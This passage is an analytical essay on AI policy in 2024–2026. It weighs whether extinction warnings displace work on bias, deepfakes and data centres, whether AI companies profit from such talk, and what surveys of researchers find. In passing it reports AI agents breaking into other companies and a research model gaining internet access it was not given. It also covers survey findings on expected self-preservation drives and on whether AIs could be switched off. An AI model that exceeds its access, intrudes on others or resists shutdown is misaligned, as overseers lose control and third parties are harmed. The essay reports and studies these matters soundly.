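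They were right about the emphasis. Harris made a similar point in her London speech, when she asked whether an old man who lost his health cover because of a faulty algorithm did not face an existential threat. Still, the declaration mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, and the governments at Bletchley commissioned the review that became the *International AI Safety Report*, which at first also covered bias.

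Britain's Online Safety Act, which made it an offence to share intimate deepfakes without consent, became law a week before the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Parliament had worked on the act for years, so the summit did not bring it about, but the government was evidently able to plan an event about catastrophic risks while passing a law against a present harm.

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said in its report *Large language models and generative AI* that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. It wanted the government to give more attention to cyberattacks, child abuse images, disinformation and the use of copyrighted work to train models. This position resembles the open letter's, but the committee also had an economic concern that the trade unionists who signed the letter had not raised.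 It thought Britain was paying too much attention to a narrow idea of safety and could miss out on an AI boom.

The French hosts gave extinction very little space at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. If talk of extinction had been keeping present harms off the agenda, this was a chance for them to return, and to some extent they did. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the summit launched a foundation for public-interest AI with $400 million. But the United States and Britain refused to sign, and most of the attention went to investment. President Macron announced €109 billion for France, and the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety.

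One summit is weak evidence, especially because the American government had changed three weeks earlier. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that covered both discrimination by AI and the testing of the most powerful models. That decision and the Paris summit suggest that the wish to build AI quickly may be the main competitor to both concerns.

### Two kinds of law

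The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. The draft banned practices such as social scoring, in which a government rates citizens on their behaviour, and set strict rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing. It had no special rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those during negotiations, with extra duties for the most capable models, and kept the rules on hiring and policing, so the final act of 2024 covers both present harms and those feared from more advanced AI.

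The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Three months later, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027. A critic could fairly point out that the proposed delay affects the rules for present harms. But the Commission's reasons had little to do with extinction. It said that the technical standards weren't ready and that it wanted to reduce the burden on business.

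U.S. states have passed far more laws on AI's present harms than on the most capable models. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025, though some only set up committees or governed how officials use AI. Just two states, California and New York, enacted laws that year aimed mainly at catastrophe from the most capable models. These counts don't show how strict each law is, but such a large gap would be surprising if warnings of catastrophe dominated state lawmaking on AI.

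California's legislators have debated AI's catastrophic risks and its present harms at the same time. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions. That same month he signed 17 bills on generative AI, including several against deepfakes. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Two weeks after that, he signed rules for companion chatbots, which some teenagers had turned to when they were suicidal.

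The failure of one California bill might support the critics. The bill, which targeted discrimination by automated decision systems, died at the end of the 2024 session, when SB 1047 was getting most of the publicity. Legislators had already narrowed the discrimination bill to employment amid opposition from business groups, which seems enough to explain its failure. Campaigners and reporters might still have fought harder for it if SB 1047 had not drawn so much attention that summer.

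Opposition to regulation has more directly threatened laws on both present harms and catastrophic risks. Colorado passed a law against AI discrimination in 2024, then postponed it the next year after businesses objected. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that would have blocked laws on both deepfakes and catastrophic risks. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

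### Autumn 2026 as a test

Warnings of extinction from AI had never been more prominent than in the autumn of 2026, which made it a good time to check whether they displace action on present harms. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill that was the most direct attempt to turn the warnings into law.

According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,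 Sanders* (2026) adds that the ban would cover systems showing warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons.

None of this would help someone misjudged by hiring software. But the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, so it probably won't take much of the legislature's time. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI safety, asked for "a more measured approach" after praising the sponsors.

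Sanders has not dropped present harms to pursue a ban on superintelligence. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, note that he was the first member of Congress to call for a halt to building data centres, and that he and Casar have also been warning about mass job losses. In June, Sanders introduced a bill to tax the stock of the largest AI companies and put the money into a public fund. Dahlkamp and Brugger also show that the two men announced their plan for a ban on 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. They were responding to the summer's AI-powered cyberattacks. Coxon's post came too late to have prompted the plan, though it probably brought the bill a larger audience.

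Voters had a chance to act on a present harm six weeks later, on 3 November, when towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 40 of the results went against data centres. Some voters approved bans or temporary halts, while others rejected proposals that would have allowed a data centre. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Voters cited local concerns about water, electricity, noise and land.

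Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Its voters also elected Sherrod Brown to the Senate after he called his opponent "the face of data centers". In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building more data centres.

Two months of headlines about extinction clearly did not stop these voters from caring about their water supply. But the warnings didn't put the question on the ballot either. By 21 September, less than two weeks after Coxon's post, Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, had already counted 34 measures due for the November ballot. Most of these had come from citizens' petitions, and collecting signatures takes time. Four more places had voted earlier in the year, all for tighter restrictions. By 13 November the total for 2026 had reached 47 measures, 46 of them decided against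 data centres, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

The warnings could have weakened opposition to data centres without changing results this one-sided. If they had cut the vote against data centres from 70% to 60% in every town, the same side would still have won everywhere. The margins would be more informative than the number of wins. Towns that hold a vote on data centres are also places where people already care about them, so they would be among the last to lose interest.

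The third development was an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed in October that it had demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On 26 October it also demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

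Here the two concerns seem to help each other. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) links the investigation to scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. An AI agent that breaks into another company frightens people who worry about losing control of AI, and it also gives consumer lawyers reason to ask whether its maker told customers the truth about its safeguards. The FTC could ask that question without waiting for Congress to pass a law about superintelligence. As Ruberry (2026) points out in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, news of the investigation came a day after technology leaders had signed an accord at the White House to regulate themselves, so their promise had not made the agency lose interest.

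The case for mutual support is limited because the FTC started its investigation in the summer, before the most famous warnings. Displacement could also still be happening inside the agency, which has a limited number of lawyers. Those who are reading Anthropic's incident reports cannot also be pursuing a firm that sells biased software to landlords. Only a comparison of the agency's caseload before and after would show whether it has dropped such work.

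### Displacement, support or independence?

So far, the warnings and the work on present harms seem to have proceeded mostly independently over the autumn, with some mutual support. The ballot measures grew out of local grievances and continued on their course. The FTC's inquiry drew on incidents that worry both camps. Nothing in either case suggests that the warnings drew attention away from present harms, but the critics' claim is about what would have happened without them. Without talk of extinction, Congress might have held hearings on hiring software that autumn, and a list of what did happen cannot rule that out.

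A proper test would compare places or periods that were alike except for the amount of extinction talk. News coverage offers the best chance of this, since Coxon's post appeared on a known day and few editors could have planned for it. Researchers could compare outlets that ran many stories about the warnings with similar outlets that ran few, and see whether stories about bias, deepfakes and data centres fell more in the first group over the following weeks. They would need to do the same for another big technology story, because any major story takes space from others. If a merger between two phone companies displaced as many stories about bias as the resignation did, the drop would not be due to the subject of extinction.

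Legislatures are harder to compare, since they react slowly and every American state heard the same warnings. Most state legislatures begin new sessions in January 2027. Comparing the number of bills on present harms in those sessions with the number in early 2026 would be a start, though the elections in between replaced many legislators. The schedules of the few committees that handle both subjects would be a better guide, because members who spend an hour on superintelligence have one less hour for deepfakes.

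## Do AI companies gain from talk of superintelligence?

Many of the people who tell legislators about superintelligence work for the companies trying to build it. Critics have found this suspicious since 2023, and they gained another reason for suspicion in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown while the company prepared the largest share offering in history.

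The critics make three charges, often together: that companies frighten people on purpose, that they profit from the fear whether or not they intend to, and that talk of superintelligence speeds up the race to build it. A company may sincerely believe its warnings and still profit from them. Some critics think that predicting superintelligence also helps bring it about.

The best proof that AI companies spread fear deliberately would be an internal document or a witness, because the accusation is about their intentions. Showing that they profit would require evidence that the warnings brought them investment, recruits or more lenient laws. Showing that the talk speeds up the race to build AI would require an example of a company or government that started building it, or built it faster, because of the talk.

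### The critics' case

In an interview on 1 October 2026, Timnit Gebru called claims that AI threatens humanity's existence overblown. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, quotes her complaint that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". Gebru says they lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing law. Existing law lets a driver injured by faulty brakes, for example, sue the manufacturer without waiting for Congress to pass a law about cars of the future. She calls the result of the lobbying regulatory capture, or rules that suit the companies they should restrain.

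Two days before that interview, the heads of several AI companies had joined President Trump at the White House to announce voluntary safety standards, which fits Gebru's description well. But companies seem to like voluntary standards whether or not their leaders warn about extinction. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was also there, though he had dissented earlier that month when the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slowdown (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*).

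Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar charge in 2023, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that corporate laboratories justify their "posturing" with pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". That summer, executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that the pair considered toothless. Hanna and Bender also complained that much of the evidence for AI's power came from the people selling it. OpenAI, for example, reported that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data, but the company would not let anyone see the data.

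That complaint was fair about GPT-4 but is less fair about some of the evidence from 2026. Anyone can check a formal mathematical proof by computer, and the companies that AI agents broke into that summer did not belong to the agents' makers.

Geoff Mulgan, a former British government adviser, thinks AI companies face a contradiction. To raise capital, their leaders must say that AI will transform the world, but if it will, private companies should hardly be in charge of it. *The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) describes seven tactics the leaders use to avoid this conclusion. In one, which Mulgan calls "amplify", they issue vague statements about existential risk every few years, and journalists and politicians stop thinking about facial recognition and copyright. In another, the "feint", they publicly call for regulation while privately lobbying against it.

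Mulgan's example of amplifying is the open letter of January 2015, which came out of a meeting in Puerto Rico, but it is a poor example of a corporate strategy. A nonprofit organised the letter, and many signatories were academics with nothing to sell. Company leaders also signed it and may have found it useful, but Mulgan would need to show that they were behind it.

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a 2025 essay by O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, is mostly about the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. O'Sullivan argues that forecasters keep placing human-level AI between five and twenty years away, which is near enough to justify huge investment now but far enough away to postpone any accountability. Once people accept that AGI is coming regardless, O'Sullivan writes, they "stop asking whether it should be built", and the companies building it can present themselves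 as humanity's reluctant guardians.

O'Sullivan's criticism applies to people who warn that AI might kill everyone but say they must build it anyway. That describes the companies better than the campaigners. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that nobody should build superintelligence, whereas Amodei wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

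### What sincerity can settle

Jacob Coxon said when he resigned from Anthropic that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". His colleagues' public agreement and the timing of his resignation support this claim. He left ten weeks before a record share offering and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, so he is unlikely to have been trying to promote it.

Alex Turner says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, a harm much closer to the present than extinction, which he still ranks as the greater danger. Since he gave up his job over weapons, he can hardly have been using extinction to avoid that subject. One person's departure is no evidence of what executives intend, but it does show that someone can fear extinction more than a nearer danger and still make a sacrifice over the nearer one.

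Several of the critics now accept that the fear is sincere. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, published two days after Coxon's post, credits Coxon with revealing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. Marcus finds it terrifying that they have talked themselves into continuing. But he also argues that a decade of such warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, a criticism that applies even if the warnings are sincere. The communication scholar Michael Serazio agrees that the warnings can be "both alarmist and advertising", and calls them part of the sales pitch "intentional or not".

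Deliberate deception is the weakest of the three charges. The case for it rests mostly on motive and timing, and the testimony of Coxon, Turner and Evan Hubinger counts against it. However, resignation letters cannot rule out that an executive who believes in the danger also chooses to mention it whenever someone asks about copyright.

### Do the warnings bring in money?

Marcus writes that every time people scream that AI will kill us all, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) explains the logic with a joke that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some of your emails. Serazio adds that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since the pause letter of March 2023.

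Investors might have put money into AI companies without the letter. ChatGPT had attracted tens of millions of users before it was written, and businesses have since bought a great deal of AI. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Sales like that give investors a reason to invest even if they don't believe AI could end the world.

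Share prices are a rough test of Marcus's claim, and so far the results are mixed. Lennard, who thinks the warnings are convenient for the industry, concedes that AI stocks fell during the September alarm. But on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model, the company's shares rose about 16%, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). A critic could say that investors had rewarded a display of caution.

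But the shares had made a double-digit gain in the previous session, before the announcement, as they recovered from a slump that had hit technology companies generally. A further gain during that rebound is weak evidence that the announcement caused it. A better test would compare Anthropic's shares in the hours after many warnings and announcements with those of AI companies that had said nothing. Nobody could have run this test before 19 November 2026, because Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until then.

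Amodei himself gives clearer evidence that a reputation for worrying is useful. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He offers this as proof that good behaviour spreads. It also means that Anthropic's concern about safety helps it hire people its rivals want, a considerable advantage in a field where a few researchers can matter a great deal.

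Fear seems less useful for selling to the public. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and "entrepreneurial empowerment". Other adverts offer help with book clubs and children's fan letters. If companies thought that talk of AI ending civilisation would attract ordinary customers, we might expect their adverts to include it.

A company that persuades officials that AI is dangerous may also lose money as a result. Parekh recalls that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Huang's dissent is also some evidence that warnings don't reliably attract investment. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI company, so if they did, he would have had as much reason as anyone to join in. The companies probably gain something from the warnings, especially in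 recruitment, but nobody has shown that they gain more than they lose.

### Lobbying for and against rules

If Mulgan is right about the feint, we would expect companies that call for regulation in public to work against it in private. He reports that around 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, that Alphabet and Meta each employ nearly 90 federal lobbyists, and that the industry spent more than $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

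These totals show how much the companies care about legislation, but not what they want from it. A company that spent a million dollars supporting mandatory safety tests would add as much to the total as one that spent a million opposing them. Alphabet and Meta also lobby about advertising, privacy and competition. To show that a company was misleading the public about what it wanted, someone would have to compare its speeches with the positions its lobbyists took on particular bills.

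"Regulatory capture" can also mean two nearly opposite things. Gebru means that companies want voluntary standards instead of enforceable law. Other critics suspect that large companies want strict, expensive rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Both are plausible, and different companies may want different things. But if a critic treats opposing a rule as dodging it and supporting a rule as capturing it, nothing a company does could refute the charge, so the charge has to be judged by what the proposed rules contain.

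In November 2026, Amodei proposed legal requirements rather than self-regulation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a company from releasing a model or even from training one. He also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

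Some of these rules might suit Anthropic. A small company would find the testing harder to pay for, and Amodei also wants to keep American export controls that hold back Chinese competitors. But a waiting period most disadvantages the company with the best model, and in late 2026 Anthropic had one of the best two. People who think Anthropic is moving far too fast also support some of the plan. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, endorses the risk assessments, the testing and the evaluators.

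Mulgan says technology leaders happily float radical ideas when they are confident that nothing will come of them. What Anthropic's lobbyists do when Congress considers a bill along these lines will be much better evidence of the company's intentions than the essay. Marcus also wants binding rules. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that he considers self-regulation and the White House framework insufficient. He therefore agrees with the essay on this point, although he accuses the doomsayers of enriching Anthropic.

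In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of AI companies explained that they want the government involved because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is a good reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone, but it is also a convenient reason for not going first. The signatories asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible.

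### Pauses and a share offering

The pauses of 2026 are worth examining closely because what a company gives up is better evidence of its beliefs than what it writes.

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of its research models had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes this second pause. The pause shows that a leading company can stop for eleven days and survive. It is weaker evidence that the company fears human extinction, because any company with a security hole has ordinary reasons to stop and fix it.

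Anthropic's delay is more informative because no accident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to make it behave as intended more reliably. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

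He also announced that Anthropic will not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. He said the company will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making future models more capable.

Forecasters quickly estimated how much time these steps would buy.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
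|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Six weeks shrink to a few days because the rest of the research continues. The same applies to the waiting periods. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that researchers barred from using the newest model can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

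The exact figures are uncertain. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent, and such forecasts have a poor record. Lifland thinks two to three days is slightly too low. The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown lasting many years, so any voluntary step might look small by comparison. Even so, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten for the pretraining delay to give the world an extra month.

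The estimate measures how much time everyone else gains, not what the delay costs Anthropic. At the rate in its prospectus, the company earns about $3.7 billion a month. The delay will cost only part of that, because Anthropic can keep selling its existing models, but falling behind OpenAI for six weeks could still be expensive. An expensive gesture that achieves little is decent evidence of sincerity, but it is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

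*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading the new essay, Häggström decided that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

Amodei has used a similar comparison himself. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, quotes a television interview in which Amodei said that AI's help with research was like going from 60 miles an hour to a possible 200, and that Anthropic had decided to "only drive at 90". By his figures, the company is moving more slowly than it could, but still 50% faster than before.

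He gave that interview on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The company had filed to go public in October. It raised $81 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), and ended the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion. Many people at the company who warn about AI presumably own shares in it.

The offering gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep going. Its prospectus lists $900.9 billion of committed spending on infrastructure, about twenty years' revenue at the rate of the previous nine months. Revenue is growing quickly and the payments will be spread over time, but the company could not stop for long and still expect to meet them. This makes the six-week delay a little more impressive, and a delay of several years hard to imagine unless a law requires it.

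The timing of the announcement does not fit the charge of marketing very well. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after the offering, when he could have done so beforehand if he had wanted to use it to sell shares. But buyers had known for years that Anthropic presented itself as the careful company, and he repeated the promise on the first day of trading, saying that business pressure would not set the pace of development.

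New shareholders will find it hard to overrule him. Fortune reported in October that most of the board is elected by a trust whose members cannot directly own the company's stock, and that the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders could therefore order a long pause, or refuse one, even if every other shareholder objected.

O'Sullivan's account of OpenAI suggests that formal powers can fail under financial pressure. In November 2023 the company's nonprofit board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them and Altman. He soon returned to OpenAI. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's mission "was never about saving humanity". That goes too far, because the quarrel was about honesty and many of the employees may have thought the board was wrong. Still,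 the board had full authority to dismiss Altman and could not keep him out, which is a reason for caution when a company promises that a trust will keep it careful.

### Does the talk hasten the race?

The best evidence that fear of AI can speed up its development is the existence of Anthropic. Amodei says that by 2016 he was working on the technology's risks and wondering whether to stay in the field. He decided that the danger depended on who built AI and how, so he and six colleagues left OpenAI to found a company that would build it carefully. Anthropic is one of the two or three companies most likely to build superintelligence, and Amodei now admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

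O'Sullivan describes a "race to the bottom of responsibility", in which each company justifies its speed by pointing to a less careful competitor. Coxon described his former colleagues' reasoning similarly. Amodei argues that competition also improves safety, because companies copy one another's safety practices, and that Anthropic has reduced the overall risk. Marcus thinks that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic may prove to be one of humanity's worst mistakes. Neither Amodei nor Marcus can show what would have happened otherwise. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so someone would have been trying to build AGI even without Anthropic, though perhaps with less competition.

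O'Sullivan also describes the prophecy as self-fulfilling, with investors putting in money because AGI seems near, researchers following the money, and governments holding off on regulating their national champions. This could happen even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Investors only have to believe that the technology will be powerful and profitable, and companies say so constantly. A warning that AI might kill everyone also implies that AI will be powerful, as Holden Karnofsky feared, but it gives people a reason to stop developing it.

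So far, the warnings of 2026 have more visibly encouraged caution than sped up AI development. After Coxon's post, several company heads endorsed a slowdown, and Anthropic took some modest steps towards one. By then the companies had already committed to data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Fear of superintelligence probably did more to start the AI race, by persuading a few talented people to found companies, than it does to speed up the race now.

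## Where do researchers stand, and how separate are the two camps?

Company heads, campaigners and journalists do most of the public talking about superintelligence, but they are a small fraction of the people who work on or study AI. Both sides have wanted to speak for the rest since at least 2016, when Oren Etzioni polled the AAAI's fellows. Surveys have since reached thousands of researchers, and the two largest produced headlines that seem to contradict each other.

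### Five per cent and three per cent

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, answered by 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kestin and Soares, who reused the question with their Harvard audience, give the average as 16.2%, which is far above the median because some respondents gave very high estimates. Yet 68% of respondents also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, a view compatible with worrying about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

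The following summer, a team at University College London asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses to their survey and found that only 3.4% of the answers to this question named existential risk. That is compatible with the earlier result, because a researcher can see a small chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something else.

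O'Donovan and colleagues offer the 3.4% figure for extinction as a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on speculative risks. But no single worry was common. Malicious use ranked first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Bias, the critics' leading example since Kate Crawford's 2016 essay, got 4.5%, and environmental damage got 1.3%. Anyone who takes the extinction figure as proof that researchers are unconcerned would have to conclude nearly the same about bias. Adding the answers about control of AI, advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears would bring the total for long-term risk to at most 12%. Combining misinformation, jobs, bias, privacy and inequality in the same way gives up to 28%, so present harms still rank well above long-term risk.

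About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the survey didn't define AGI. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%). Under the distraction hypothesis, we would expect them to name privacy less often. However, both groups are small, and a correlation can't show how belief in AGI affects people's other concerns.

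The two teams distrust each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

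In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that 15% of the people contacted took part. The rival survey's response rate was 4% by her count, but O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the questionnaire. Grace's best evidence against bias is that people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so activists cannot have produced the result. But this also means that many respondents were guessing about something they had hardly considered.

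The wording of the questions greatly affected the answers. Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second date should not be 69 years later.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts ran it again in 2024 and in October 2025 promised the results "soon", but does not seem to have published them. The nearest replacement is a panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute questions repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the panel split in 2025 over whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% and another quarter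 at only 30%. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved 14 years before that deadline, with a computer-checked proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude that the newsletter Understanding AI reported in November 2026. This doesn't refute the 30% forecast, since events with a 30% chance often happen.

### Tools or agents?

Neither of these surveys explains why experts who know the same technology disagree so much about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (roughly 10%) responded.

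Of these, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must have agreed with both statements. Those answers can be consistent, because the second statement does not mention AGI. A researcher who thinks AGI is a century away can still fear that someone will use next year's model to attack a power grid.

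The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each of five of Field's statements, and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
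| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, so their averages are rough. Still, the three groups nearly agree that advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but disagree far more about whether an off switch would work.

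Field found that the answers clustered. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could switch them off and that others exaggerate the risks, and they tended to want AGI sooner. People who expected AIs to develop drives of their own tended to take catastrophe seriously. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

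The people who held the tool view also knew less about AI safety research. Field's main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of it.

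Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The link could just as easily run the other way, since people who consider a danger imaginary have little reason to read about it. The link is also weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. A more striking comparison concerns scalable oversight, or methods of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew the subject thought we could always turn AI off, against 41% of the rest, but that 15% is roughly four of about 25 people.

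Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43% were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for training a model to make as few errors as possible on its examples, though many of them presumably do this in their work. Half of the sample expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, but far fewer knew the term for the theory that predicts it.

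Field also tested whether reading would change people's opinions. Each person read one of four short passages, including one by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention AGI, but opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's passage might have changed more minds, though a few paragraphs are a weak substitute for knowing a field, and newcomers at the Harvard event did raise their estimates after an hour.

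### What risk specialists fear most

Field's respondents mostly build or study AI systems. For their Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited specialists in the harm AI might do. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Sharing reasons clears up misunderstandings, and anonymity keeps famous participants from swaying the others.

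The 272 experts came from 37 countries. They answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues used a list of 24 risks from the same MIT repository that Allaham and colleagues used to sort news stories. For each risk within their expertise, the experts estimated the harm over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

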